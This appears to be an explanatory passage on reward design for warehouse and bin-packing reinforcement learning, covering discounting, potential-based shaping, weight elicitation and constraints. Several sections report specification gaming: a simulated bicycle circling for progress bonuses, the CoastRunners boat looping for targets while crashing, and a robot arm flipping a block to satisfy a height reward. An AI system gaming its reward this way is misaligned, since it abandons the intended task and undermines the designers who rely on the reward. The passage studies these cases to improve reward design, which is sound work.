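Many warehouses never close, so there may be no natural end point for totalling rewards. The usual solution is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Rimélé, Grangier and colleagues (2021) argue in *E-commerce warehousing* that this doesn't suit a warehouse, where an hour saved in the afternoon is worth as much as an hour saved in the morning. They train their system on the long-run average reward instead. The learner subtracts the average reward so far from each new reward, which keeps the totals finite.

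Other designers treat the discount factor as a setting to tune. *Storehouse* (Cestero, Metelli and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated warehouse for testing learning methods. For one of those methods, the best combination of settings found had a discount factor of 0.23, which makes a reward three steps ahead count for about 1 per cent of an immediate one. That may well help training, but a warehouse manager is unlikely to care so little about what happens three moves ahead.

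### What published systems reward

Researchers have trained quite a few systems to run parts of a warehouse, but none of those described here is rewarded for filling space. In most of them, the space is fixed and the reward is for speed.

Rimélé and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which robots carry whole shelves to a human picker and then return them to storage. The system chooses only the zone for each returning shelf, and its reward depends on how long the robots take to complete each round trip. With 34 shelves and 36 places to put them, the warehouse stays about equally full wherever the shelves go, so a reward for utilisation would have taught the system almost nothing. The trained system cut travel time by about 15 per cent compared with random placement, while the best simple rule they tested cut it by 10 to 12 per cent.

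Alam, Tanha and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Digital Twin Framework for Warehouse Logistics Automation Optimization*, used a more elaborate formula for a system that assigns products to one of four zones:

reward = picking time saved − 0.3 × cost of moving the item + 0.2 × change in the zone's performance

The zone's performance is itself a weighted sum, with weights of 0.35 for the rate of fulfilled orders, 0.25 for running out of stock, 0.25 for turnover and 0.15 for the cost of holding stock. Rack capacity acts only as a limit, because the software removes full zones from the available choices. Average picking time in the simulation was 118 seconds, compared with 169 seconds under a fixed assignment of products to zones.

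The formula gives positive weights to both running out of stock and holding costs, although a manager wants less of each. Unless the code reverses them when it puts the four quantities on a common scale, which Alam and colleagues don't mention, an empty shelf would raise the reward. They chose the weights by trying values between 0.1 and 0.5, aiming to keep picking time dominant, and report that some of the higher values restricted useful moves or made early training unstable. A weight that works well in training may not match what a wasted trip costs the company. But in a survey of 24 expert practitioners that Knox reports in the lecture, 92 per cent had also designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

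*Storehouse* defines a reward function for a system that moves boxes around a small grid. The penalty is 1 point for an invalid move, 0.9 for idling when there is work to do, and between 0 and 0.5 for a delivery. Delivering the oldest box carries no penalty, since the aim is to ship goods in the order they arrived. Nothing in the formula refers to space, and the results suggest that a full warehouse can be a handicap. Cestero and colleagues wrote two sets of rules by hand for comparison. One stored new arrivals first, which kept the grid nearly full, until some boxes blocked the way to others. The other put deliveries first, with the aim of emptying the warehouse, and scored higher.

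They also found that some measures of success make sense only in combination. Before tuning, two of the learning methods produced agents that never delivered a box. Only the count of delivered boxes showed this failure. The agents still looked good on average box age and on how often they broke the oldest-first rule, because an agent that delivers nothing can't deliver in the wrong order.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Order Picking in Warehouse Operations* (2024) has the simplest formula of the group. A picker loses one point for each storage location it passes and gains R points for each item it picks up. With R = 8, passing seven locations to collect two items earns −7 + 8 × 2 = 9 points. With R = 3, the same trip scores −1. R therefore determines how far it is worth travelling for an item.

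That formula gives every item the same value, and a reward per litre would likewise value a crate of packing foam the same as a crate of medicine. Volume is also a poor measure of how useful the stock is. In one warehouse with about 25,000 products, Bartholdi and Hackman found little correlation between how often customers requested a product and how much volume of it moved. Customers rarely requested about 20,000 of those products, and products like these take up most of the space in a warehouse. A system rewarded only for volume would have little reason to keep the popular products within reach.

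The tote study gives the system an estimate of how full a tote is, but its main reward measures emptied containers. All of these studies took the building, the stock and the racks as fixed and addressed only the remaining decisions, so they don't show that utilisation is unimportant.

This is also why none of these systems could have tried the worst plans in the table. Alam's can only pick a zone and Rimélé's can only put a shelf back, so neither can order empty boxes or throw stock away. These restrictions leave fewer ways for a flawed reward to do damage, but they also rule out useful actions, since a system that can't repack containers can't consolidate them. A bad measure can still favour the wrong plan among the actions that remain. If the manager permits only repacking, a reward for space occupied is higher for doing nothing (0.80) than for repacking (0.65).

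### Asking why storage matters

All these choices are easier with some idea of what the storage is for. Shi and Knox propose a procedure for turning a task described in ordinary language into a reward function. The designer works out why the objectives matter before writing any formulas, an idea Shi and Knox take from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. The designer lists every objective that comes to mind, asks why each one matters, and then asks the same about the answers until only things that matter for their own sake remain. In their driving example, avoiding traffic and construction are both ways of saving time, and avoiding tolls is a way of saving money.

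In the warehouse, the first list might include filling the shelves, keeping the aisles clear and not throwing goods away. Filling the shelves matters because empty space still costs rent. Clear aisles let workers reach the goods quickly and let people get out in a fire. Keeping the goods matters because customers have ordered them or soon will. After a few rounds, the list might contain low costs, orders on time, undamaged goods and nobody hurt. "Maximise storage" is no longer on it, because it was only a means to low costs and prompt orders. Rewarding a means as if it were the end can lead a system to pursue the means at the expense of the end.

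The procedure gives no firm rule for when to stop. Low costs matter because the company wants profits, but one could go on to ask why profits matter. Shi and Knox ask only that the final list cover the original objectives satisfactorily, which is a matter of judgement. The answers also depend on the company. *Warehouse Storage* describes companies that store other firms' goods and charge by the pallet each month, while their own costs depend on floor area. Such a company earns income from each occupied position, so if a customer will pay to store 200 cubic metres of empty boxes, bringing them in may be the best plan in the table.

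Next, the designer finds something measurable for each objective. Costs can be measured in pounds per week, and promptness by the number of late orders. Safety is harder, because a good warehouse may go years without an injury, leaving the system nothing to learn from. When a quantity isn't observable during training, Shi and Knox suggest replacing it with one of its causes, such as forklift speed near people. When a system could game a measure, they suggest using several that are hard to game together. Goods per container volume and goods as a share of the building make a reasonable pair, because getting rid of the bicycles raises the first and lowers the second. How well this protects the warehouse depends on the weights, since a large enough weight on the first measure would still reward getting rid of the bicycles.

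### Removing measures that overlap

By this point the designer probably has too many measures, and some of them overlap. Shi and Knox draw the candidates as a graph, with an arrow from each measure to any other it affects. Each candidate has a cost, such as the cost of measuring it. The designer marks the measures the reward must account for, then looks for the lowest-cost set that covers them. A measure is covered if it is in the reward, or if the graph shows at least one cause for it and all its causes are covered.

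Suppose the designer wants to account for late orders and forklift costs. Slow retrieval leads to both. Picking mistakes also make orders late, because someone has to send the right item afterwards. Suppose also that it costs 2 to measure retrieval time, 3 to measure forklift costs, 4 to measure late orders and 5 to measure picking mistakes. Measuring late orders and forklift costs directly costs 7, as does measuring retrieval time and picking mistakes. The cheapest option is to measure retrieval time and late orders, which costs 6, because retrieval time already accounts for forklift costs. A large graph has too many combinations to check by hand, but Shi and Knox show that finding the cheapest set of measurements is equivalent to finding the maximum flow through a network of pipes, for which fast algorithms exist.

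Now suppose the designer notices that robots in a hurry make more mistakes, and adds an arrow from retrieval time to picking mistakes. Retrieval time then covers everything, at a cost of 2. The new arrow is correct, but it makes the reward worse, because rewarding fast retrieval alone would encourage the rushing that causes the mistakes and the late orders. An arrow shows only that one thing affects another, not whether it helps or harms, or by how much.

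Asking why things matter leads a designer from means to ends, but looking for a cover that is easy to measure can lead back to means. That would conflict with Knox's own advice in the lecture to specify how to measure outcomes and "not how to achieve them". A cautious designer could keep late orders in the reward however hard they are to measure.

The method also assumes that someone can work out the causes. In a warehouse these often form loops, as when full shelves slow down picking and slow picking leaves the shelves full. Shi and Knox break such loops by ordering the measures in time, based on which becomes measurable first. If parts of the causal graph are unknown, they offer a rougher method that starts from the measures the designer cares about most and replaces expensive ones with cheaper causes until the total fits a budget. Neither approach reveals a causal link that nobody thought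 of, such as tightly packed containers damaging lampshades.

### Setting the weights

Shi and Knox combine the surviving measures in a weighted sum, and find the weights by asking someone to compare imaginary outcomes. Suppose the reward has two terms, weekly costs in pounds and the number of late orders, and the manager is sure that avoiding a late order is worth between £0 and £400. The first question is whether the manager would pay £1,200 more a week to have six fewer late orders. A "no" means that avoiding each one is worth less than £200. The second question uses £600 instead, and a "yes" means the value is more than £100. The third uses £900, and another "no" leaves a range of £100 to £150. Each answer halves the range, so two more would leave a range about £12 wide.

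With more terms, the possible weights fill a region in several dimensions, and each answer rules out the part on one side of a plane. The method chooses questions whose planes pass near the middle of what remains. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of terms. Because the outcomes are invented, the designer can round the figures to make them easier to compare.

Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict one another, because the method never asks about anything earlier answers have settled. This is convenient, but it also hides mistakes. If the manager would really pay £210 to avoid a late order and wrongly says no to the first question, every later question will concern values below £200. The manager will answer yes to them all, and the estimate will settle just under £200 with no sign of the error. Repeating an early question in different words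 would be an easy precaution. Other ways of learning weights from preferences allow for such errors.

A weighted sum also assumes that the tenth late order matters as much as the first. If the tenth would lose the company a major customer, the designer has to notice that and add a separate term. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether managers can answer such questions reliably, or whether the resulting rewards train better systems than rewards designed by trial and error.

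Even so, the exercise can change which plan in the table is best. Consolidation brought in £300 a week after a one-off cost of £1,000. Suppose the tighter packing also slows retrieval enough to make two more orders late each week, and that a late order costs about £125, judging by the manager's answers. The weekly gain shrinks to £50, so the plan takes 20 weeks to pay for itself instead of less than four. If the stock will sell within three months, consolidation won't recover its cost, and the manager should leave the containers half empty.

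## Rewarding progress step by step

A manager can judge a bin once it is packed, so the most direct reward for a packing robot is a single score at the end. This score can express the goal accurately, but the robot learns slowly from it. Designers usually spread the reward over the run or add bonuses for signs of progress, and either change can alter which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Why a single score teaches slowly

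Suppose a robot places 50 boxes and then receives a single reward of 0.62 for filling 62 per cent of the bin. Its recent runs averaged 0.60. One good placement may have made the difference, or several good ones may have outweighed some bad ones, and the score doesn't show which. Because the score is above average, a policy gradient method makes all 50 placements more likely, including any mistakes. Good placements turn up more often in high-scoring runs, so the undeserved credit for mistakes eventually averages out, but this can take a great many runs.

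Methods that estimate the return from each action have a different problem. The simplest of them update each estimate from the next one, so the effect of a reward moves back only one step per run. If every estimate starts at zero and the only reward comes with the fiftieth box, the first run changes only the estimate for the fiftieth placement. The second run can change the estimate for the forty-ninth, and it takes at least 50 runs to change the estimate for the first placement, even if the robot meets the same arrangements every time. More elaborate methods spread the effect faster, but none of them helps if the score is all or nothing, such as one point for a bin at least 90 per cent full, and the untrained robot never earns the point.

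A single final score can still work. *One4Many-StablePacker* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 earlier learning systems for packing boxes whose sizes are all known in advance. Five of them reward only the finished packing, and six reward each step. For boxes that arrive one after another, *Learning Practically Feasible Policies for Online 3D Bin Packing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that rewarding each step works better than rewarding the final fill.

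### Splitting the fill among the boxes

Shi and Majewicz Fey (2026), in *SHORE*, train a simulated robot that sees five waiting boxes at a time. It chooses which one to pack, which way to turn it and where to put it, without knowing what will arrive later. The simulator releases the box just above its target and runs for 80 milliseconds. The placement counts as stable if no box in the stack ends up more than 2 centimetres from its intended position. A stable placement earns

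reward = volume of the box ÷ volume of the bin

An unstable placement earns nothing and ends the run. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones, so the total equals the share of the bin that the robot filled before the run ended. For example, boxes that take up 3, 5 and 2 per cent of the bin earn 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02, for a total of 0.10.

The robot now gets a reward after every box, but the reward is the same wherever the box goes, provided the stack holds. A box that fills 3 per cent of the storage space earns 0.03 whether the robot puts it in the corner or in the middle of the floor, where it spoils the space for three later boxes. The robot misses out on reward only when those later boxes don't fit, and it still has to learn that the earlier placement was the cause.

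Gao and colleagues use a score that reacts sooner. They divide the packed volume by the volume of the space up to the current top of the stack, and use the change in that ratio as the reward for each placement. Suppose the floor has room for four identical boxes and two are already side by side, so the ratio is 0.5. A third box on the floor raises it to 0.75 and earns 0.25. If the robot instead puts the third box on top of one of the others, the stack is twice as high and only three of the eight places are full, so the ratio falls to 0.375 and the reward is −0.125.

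These rewards also add up to the final score, because each intermediate ratio is added in one reward and subtracted in the next. However, they can penalise a placement even when no better one was available. Once four boxes cover the floor, the ratio is 1, and a fifth box has to start a new layer. Wherever the robot puts it, the ratio falls to 0.625 and the reward is −0.375. The robot has to learn that no placement would have avoided this penalty.

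### What a collapse costs

Under SHORE's reward, a robot whose stack collapses loses only the reward it could have earned from the remaining boxes. Suppose the bin is 80 per cent full and the last box would add another 2 per cent. If that box brings down the whole stack, the robot keeps the 0.80 it has already earned, although someone may have to empty the bin and start again.

SHORE's robot can't choose to stop, since a run continues until it has packed every box, no visible box fits or a placement fails. In a variant that allowed stopping, leaving out the last box would earn nothing more, while trying it would earn 0.02 times the chance that the stack holds. The robot should therefore try at any risk of collapse below 100 per cent. If the designer charges 0.80 for a collapse, and p is the probability of one, trying is worth

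(1 − p) × 0.02 − p × 0.80

This is positive only if p is below 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4 per cent.

SHORE's own reward discourages collapses early on, when a collapse would forfeit nearly everything the robot could pack. But this deterrent weakens as the bin fills and more goods are at risk.

Shi and Majewicz Fey account for risk in the learning method rather than the reward. They train a separate network to predict the chance that a placement will hold, and multiply that by the expected return if it does. A placement with a 95 per cent chance of holding that leads to 0.40 of the bin being filled is worth 0.38. One with a 99 per cent chance that leads to 0.37 is worth about 0.37, so the riskier placement is better. Many earlier systems forbid placements that look unstable, which rules out such trade-offs.

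The extra network also speeds up learning. It learns from the robot's placements and from up to eight alternatives per step, which the researchers test in copies of the simulation. SHORE filled 73 per cent of the bin after about 400,000 training steps, whereas the same learner without the stability predictions needed about a million. The slower learner eventually did about as well. So a designer can sometimes give the learner more information about each step without adding anything to the reward.

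### How well the robot packs

The main test uses 60 boxes in 12 sizes, and the boxes' total volume is 86.6 per cent of the bin's. The researchers trained each system three times and tested it with the boxes arriving in 50 random orders. No system ever packed all 60 boxes.

| System | Average fill | Boxes placed | Collapses per 100 placements | Runs ending in a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHORE | 0.734 | 50.8 | 1.03 | 53% |
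| GOPT+ | 0.715 | 50.6 | 1.20 | 61% |
| GOPT | 0.588 | 41.1 | 0.63 | 26% |

GOPT is an existing packing system that has to take the next box in the queue and can't turn it. Shi and Majewicz Fey built GOPT+ by giving GOPT the same choices as SHORE, so GOPT+ is the closer comparison. Most of SHORE's lead over GOPT disappears once GOPT can choose and turn its boxes, although GOPT+ also differs slightly in how it learns. SHORE still leads by about two percentage points, with slightly fewer collapses. On an easier set of 40 boxes, GOPT+ did better, with a fill of 0.683 against SHORE's 0.657 and collapses in 5 per cent of runs against SHORE's 16 per cent. SHORE's figures for that set come from a single training run.

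At one collapse per 100 placements, more than half of SHORE's runs end in a collapse, because a run has about 50 placements. The average fill still counts everything the robot packed before the collapse. If the manager lost 0.80 of a bin with each collapse, SHORE would score 0.734 − 0.53 × 0.80 = 0.31, GOPT+ would score 0.23 and GOPT 0.38. GOPT, which packs the least, would then be the best system. It overtakes SHORE once the loss per collapse exceeds about 0.54 of a bin.

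This comparison is rough, because a robot trained with such a penalty would presumably pack more cautiously, and because some of the "collapses" are mild. A box that shifts by 3 centimetres ends the run even if the stack stays up. Still, the ranking of the three systems depends on a penalty that the reward leaves out.

### Extra terms for tidy packing

Other researchers add terms for qualities that volume alone doesn't capture. Zhao and colleagues worked with a real robot arm that reaches into the bin from one side. Trained on volume alone, it spread boxes evenly over the floor, and the ones nearest the arm got in its way later. Forcing it to fill the far side first reduced the fill considerably. The researchers therefore added a smaller incentive, based on the volume above all the spots that the arm can reach in a straight line without hitting anything:

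reward = 10 × box's share of the bin + 0.1 × reachable share of the bin

In tests with the real arm, collisions occurred in 2 per cent of packing sequences with the extra term and 35 per cent without it. The robot still filled 71 per cent of the bin.

The reward for volume has a hundred times the weight of the reward for reachable space, but the robot earns it only once for each box, whereas it is rewarded again at every step for space that was already reachable. In the real tests it packed 49 boxes on average, so a typical box took up about 1.5 per cent of the bin and earned 0.15 for volume. The robot can earn up to 0.1 per step for reachable space while the bin is nearly empty, about two thirds as much. It can't increase its total by choosing small boxes to prolong the run, because it has to pack boxes in the order they arrive.

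In *Spatial Heuristic Strategy based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing*, Li and Xu (2026) penalise uneven stacks. After each placement, they compare the average height where the box stands with the average height in a band around it, and divide the difference by the height of the bin. If the result is 0.05 or less, there is no penalty. Between 0.05 and 0.30, the penalty is half the result, and above 0.30 it is 0.05 plus twice the square of the result. The penalty jumps from 0.15 to 0.23 at 0.30.

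Suppose the first box is 30 per cent as high as the bin and covers a quarter of the floor. It earns 0.075 for its volume and loses 0.15 for standing above the surface around it, so the robot is worse off than if it had placed nothing. Filling the space around the box later makes the surface level again but doesn't restore the 0.15. If many of the remaining placements would lose more than they earn, a policy that makes the bin unusable early could get a higher return than one that packs it well.

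That doesn't seem to have happened. Li and Xu trained with and without the penalty in six settings, and the penalty increased the fill by 3.6 to 4.4 percentage points in every one. A level surface leaves more room for later boxes, so the penalty immediately registers a loss that would otherwise appear much later.

Zhao's extra term and Li and Xu's penalty have different purposes. A manager wants the arm to avoid collisions, so Zhao's term can rightly change which packing is best. Li and Xu penalise an uneven surface mainly because it predicts a poor fill. Adding a reward for intermediate progress to speed up learning of another goal is called *reward shaping*, and the designer usually wants it to leave the best policy unchanged.

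### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

A simple bonus for progress can make a system avoid its goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a short track. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To help the learner, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point. After enough round trips, this adds up to more than the 100 points for arriving, and the reward never makes it worthwhile to stop.

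Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had a similar problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same risk for a football robot that gets a bonus for getting the ball, since it could earn more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

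Subtracting 3 points for every move back fixes the reward in Klassen's bicycle example. Going forward and then back now earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added any bonus.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a *potential*, written Φ (phi), which assigns a number to each state. It can be any estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is the discounted change in potential:

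bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Consider a run that goes from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. The return discounts the second bonus by γ and the third by γ², so together the bonuses add

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only the two ends remain:

γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends at s₃, and the designer gives the finished state a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on the starting state, so every run from the same start gains or loses the same amount, whatever its route or length, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel in every possible run and so also in the average. In a task that never ends, a discount factor below 1 shrinks the leftover term towards zero, as long as the potential is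 bounded.

The same cancellation works from any point in a run. Klassen's slides show that shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by exactly Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. The value of any policy from that state falls by the same amount, so a policy within 0.01 of the best possible return under the shaped reward is also within 0.01 of the best under the original. The guarantee therefore also covers the imperfect policies that training usually produces.

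Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other form of bonus for moving between states can change the best policy in some task. Suppose a bonus is 0.1 larger for one route between two states than for another. If the original reward favours the second route by 0.05, the bonus reverses the choice. A designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the task, for example that the original rewards never differ by so little. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

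### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential for a state is the highest return the robot can still expect from it. Suppose a bin is 30 per cent full and good packing could add another 50 per cent, so the potential is 0.50. The robot places a box that fills 2 per cent of the bin, and there is no discounting. If the box goes in the corner, it leaves room for another 48 per cent, and the robot receives 0.02 for volume plus −0.02 for the change in potential, which is 0. If the box goes in the middle of the floor, it leaves room for only 42 per cent, and the robot receives 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. The immediate reward includes the full 6 per cent of the bin lost by the worse placement, so the robot doesn't need to look ahead.

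Anyone who knew this potential would already have solved the packing problem, so designers estimate it. Ng and colleagues did so for a robot that crossed a grid and was penalised 1 point per step. Each move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, so they expected about 0.8 steps of progress per move and set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

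According to the Brown University slides, a poor estimate can direct the learner's exploration to the wrong places and slow training, but the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared this kind of shaping with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to the size of their weights, which could save a designer a lot of tuning.

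### Applying the theorem to packing

The theorem also explains why SHORE's step-by-step reward has the same best policy as a single score for the final fill. Suppose the original reward is only that final score, the potential is the fill so far, and there is no discounting. Each box before the last then earns a bonus equal to its share of the bin. At the last box, the potential drops to zero, which subtracts all the earlier bonuses, and the final score is added. If that box takes the bin from 78 to 80 per cent full, the robot receives 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02, which is the box's share. Every box therefore earns its share of the bin, as it does under SHORE's reward.

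SHORE gives a failed placement a reward of zero, which the calculation shows is correct only if a collapsed bin is worth as much as it was just before the collapse. A designer who considers a collapsed bin worthless should give the last step 0 − 0.80 = −0.80 if the bin was 80 per cent full, and −0.10 if it was 10 per cent full, so that every collapsed run has a return of zero. A fixed penalty of 0.80 would be too severe for an early collapse, unless the collapse itself also does harm. The theorem doesn't determine which penalty is right, because it preserves whatever value the final score gives a collapse.

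Gao and colleagues use the theorem to justify a bonus for level stacks. Their potential is −β times the gap between the highest and second-highest tops in the stack, where β is a constant. This measure is crude because two equally tall towers with a hole between them would seem to count as level. A crude potential is acceptable if the bonus meets the theorem's conditions, but their bonus may not meet them.

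Without discounting, the bonuses cancel completely only if the potential returns to zero at the end. Suppose one packing fills 80 per cent of the space and leaves a gap of 0.2, while another fills 79 per cent and is perfectly level. If β is 0.1 and the potential doesn't return to zero, the first scores 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 and the second 0.79, so the bonus reverses their order. Returning the potential to zero would add 0.02 back to the first packing's score. The published formula omits this step. Its sign is also the opposite of the potential's, so it would reward a growing gap unless its weight is negative.

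In their experiments, the full system nevertheless filled an average of 72.9 per cent of the space across seven test sets, compared with 68.9 per cent without the combined reward. Better training may justify a small distortion of the goal, and a designer can check whether it does by measuring the fill directly. The theorem matters most when there is no reliable measure to check against.

### The boat that circled for targets

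OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

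The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the points as a shaping reward that fails because it isn't potential-based. The boat circles because a lap of the lagoon earns points and leaves it where it started, with all three targets back in place. If each target is worth 10 points, a lap earns 30. Under potential-based shaping, a lap that ends in the state where it began would earn nothing overall. The designer could set the potential to 10 times the number of targets that are down, so that the boat loses 10 points whenever one reappears and a lap earns 30 − 30 = 0.

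That change alone would not get the boat to race. If the points are the only reward, turning them into changes in potential gives every policy the same return from the starting line, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere. Shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, but there is no original reward for racing here. The designer would need to add one, such as 1,000 points for finishing and a penalty of 1 for every second on the course. Distance along the track would then make a better potential than targets, because the boat would gain points by driving forwards and lose them by turning back.

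Rewarding each target only once would also stop the boat from circling, since the lagoon would be worth just 30 points. But the boat might still make a long detour to collect them. Checking for loops is not enough, because bonuses can change the best route without creating a loop.

### The robot arm that flipped a block

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a robot arm from a 2017 study by Popov and colleagues. The arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down and left it there, which was much easier than stacking it.

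Suppose both blocks are 3 centimetres high. The red block's bottom face is then 3 centimetres above the table both when the block sits on the blue one and when it lies upside down on the table. The two results get the same reward, and training is likely to find the easier one first.

Giving this reward only at the end of the run would not help, because the final measurement is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of success, in which the red block's top face is above its bottom face and its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block. They add that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

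If the reward for the finished stack were correct, the designer could safely keep height as a potential. Suppose a correct stack earns 1 point, the potential is 0.1 for each centimetre of height, and there is no discounting. Flipping the block would earn 0.3 straight away, but the arm would lose it when the run ended and the potential returned to zero. Stacking the block correctly would earn and lose the same 0.3, but would also earn the 1 point. The arm might still waste part of its training flipping blocks, because height would be a misleading guide, but flipping would no longer earn as much as stacking.

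## Trading storage against other aims

Dense storage makes some goods harder to reach, so a designer has to balance storage against other aims, such as fast retrieval, a reasonable workload and safety. The designer can maximise a weighted sum of the aims, or maximise one aim and set limits on the rest.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a system can stack goods in three ways:

| Stacking | Goods stored (m³) | Average retrieval time (seconds) |
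|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 600 | 40 |
| Medium | 700 | 60 |
| Deep | 900 | 80 |

A weighted sum might be

score = cubic metres stored − w × seconds

The weight w is the number of cubic metres of storage the manager would give up to make the average retrieval one second faster. At w = 7.4, deep stacking scores 308 and shallow stacking 304. At w = 7.6, deep stacking scores 292 and shallow stacking 296. Raising the weight by less than 3 per cent therefore switches the system from deep to shallow stacking, which stores a third less. The ranking of packing systems that Shi and Majewicz Fey tested depended in the same way on the penalty for a collapsed stack.

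Only the ratio between weights matters, as Shi and Knox point out, so a storage weight of 10 is meaningless without the other weights and the units.

Medium stacking never scores highest, whatever the weight. Moving from shallow to medium stacking gains 100 cubic metres for 20 extra seconds, and moving from medium to deep gains another 200 for the same delay. Any weight that makes the first step worthwhile therefore makes the second even more worthwhile. A manager who wants an average retrieval time of at most a minute would choose medium stacking, but no weighted sum of these two measures can express that choice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) describes this as a known weakness of weighted sums, which miss good compromises wherever the trade-off curve bends inward.

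Weights can also imply exchange rates that nobody would accept if they saw them written out. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took nine published reward functions and calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. Suppose a completed trip scores 100, parking scores 0 and crashing halfway scores −900. Nine completed trips then offset one crash, so with 10-kilometre trips, a car that crashes every 95 kilometres scores the same as a parked one. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, but even under the strictest, driving would score as well as parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

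A mild crash penalty is useful in training because a car that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Why weights are hard to tune

In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) call the usual trial-and-error tuning of weights a "semi-blind manual process", because the designer sees only the results of the few weightings tried. This tuning also leaves engineers to guess how much storage a faster order is worth, which is the manager's decision.

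The effect of changing an aim's weight in the reward is hard to predict. Doubling the weight rarely doubles what the system achieves, and can even reduce it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write models of business processes. Giving correct syntax 60 per cent of the reward lowered the syntax score to 0.662, from 0.926 under a reward without the extra weighting. The heavier weight seems to have steered training towards worse policies overall. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the smallest penalty tested for entering lava in a simulated world, 0.01, cut visits almost to the minimum, so larger penalties had little further effect. Combining the reward and penalty terms later in the learning calculation gave more gradual control.

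Each additional aim makes it harder to find penalty weights that work. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021), a simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty weights, and many of them worked. They then added a second requirement, to stay off lava 99 per cent of the time, and tried all 49 combinations of weights. Only two produced a character that met both requirements and still did its main task well. When they added a third requirement, to avoid running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked.

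Hayes and colleagues recommend training a range of policies and letting the people in charge choose among the outcomes. The manager would then see a table like the stacking one and would not have to think about w. But this requires more training. Shah and Jeewa, for example, varied their weights in steps of 0.1, which took 11 settings for two aims and 64 for three. And if each policy comes from a weighted sum, medium stacking will still be missing from the table.

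### Setting a limit

If the manager asks for as much storage as possible with an average retrieval time of at most 60 seconds, medium stacking is the best of the three plans. A small change in the limit can still change the plan, since a limit of 59 seconds would require shallow stacking. But a manager can judge whether the limit should be 59 or 60 seconds much more easily than whether a second is worth 7.4 or 7.6 cubic metres of storage.

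Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) also argue in *Position* that limits make designers more accountable than penalty weights do. Lowering a weight from 7.6 to 7.4 looks like routine tuning, even if retrieval becomes twice as slow. Raising a retrieval-time limit from 40 seconds to 80 openly relaxes the requirement, and anyone can check whether the system meets it. They recommend weights for preferences and limits for non-negotiable requirements.

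A designer can enforce some limits without any learning. US rules require 18 inches (about 46 centimetres) of clearance below fire sprinklers, so the designer can remove every placement that would extend into that space. The system then can't break the rule, even during training. Average retrieval time is harder to control this way because it depends on thousands of placements, and no single one breaks the limit. A reinforcement learner has to discover which combinations of actions stay within it.

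### Emptying containers at Amazon

The tote study mentioned earlier, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, deals with limits of this kind. Sikata Sengupta and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania simulated *consolidation*, in which people and robots move items from a partly filled *source* tote into one or more partly filled *destination* totes. The source tote leaves the station when empty, and a destination tote leaves when full.

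The company wants to use its storage space better so that it has room for new stock. Partly filled totes waste space, and combining their contents frees whole totes. The researchers therefore reward the number of source totes emptied per hour. This reward is easier to learn from than the state of the whole building, but it is a proxy. For example, emptying a small tote counts as much as emptying a large one.

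The software goes through the tote positions one at a time, making 1,440 decisions per simulated day. It can skip a tote or send it to a station, and if it sends it, it chooses between a person and a robot and between source and destination. Four limits apply:

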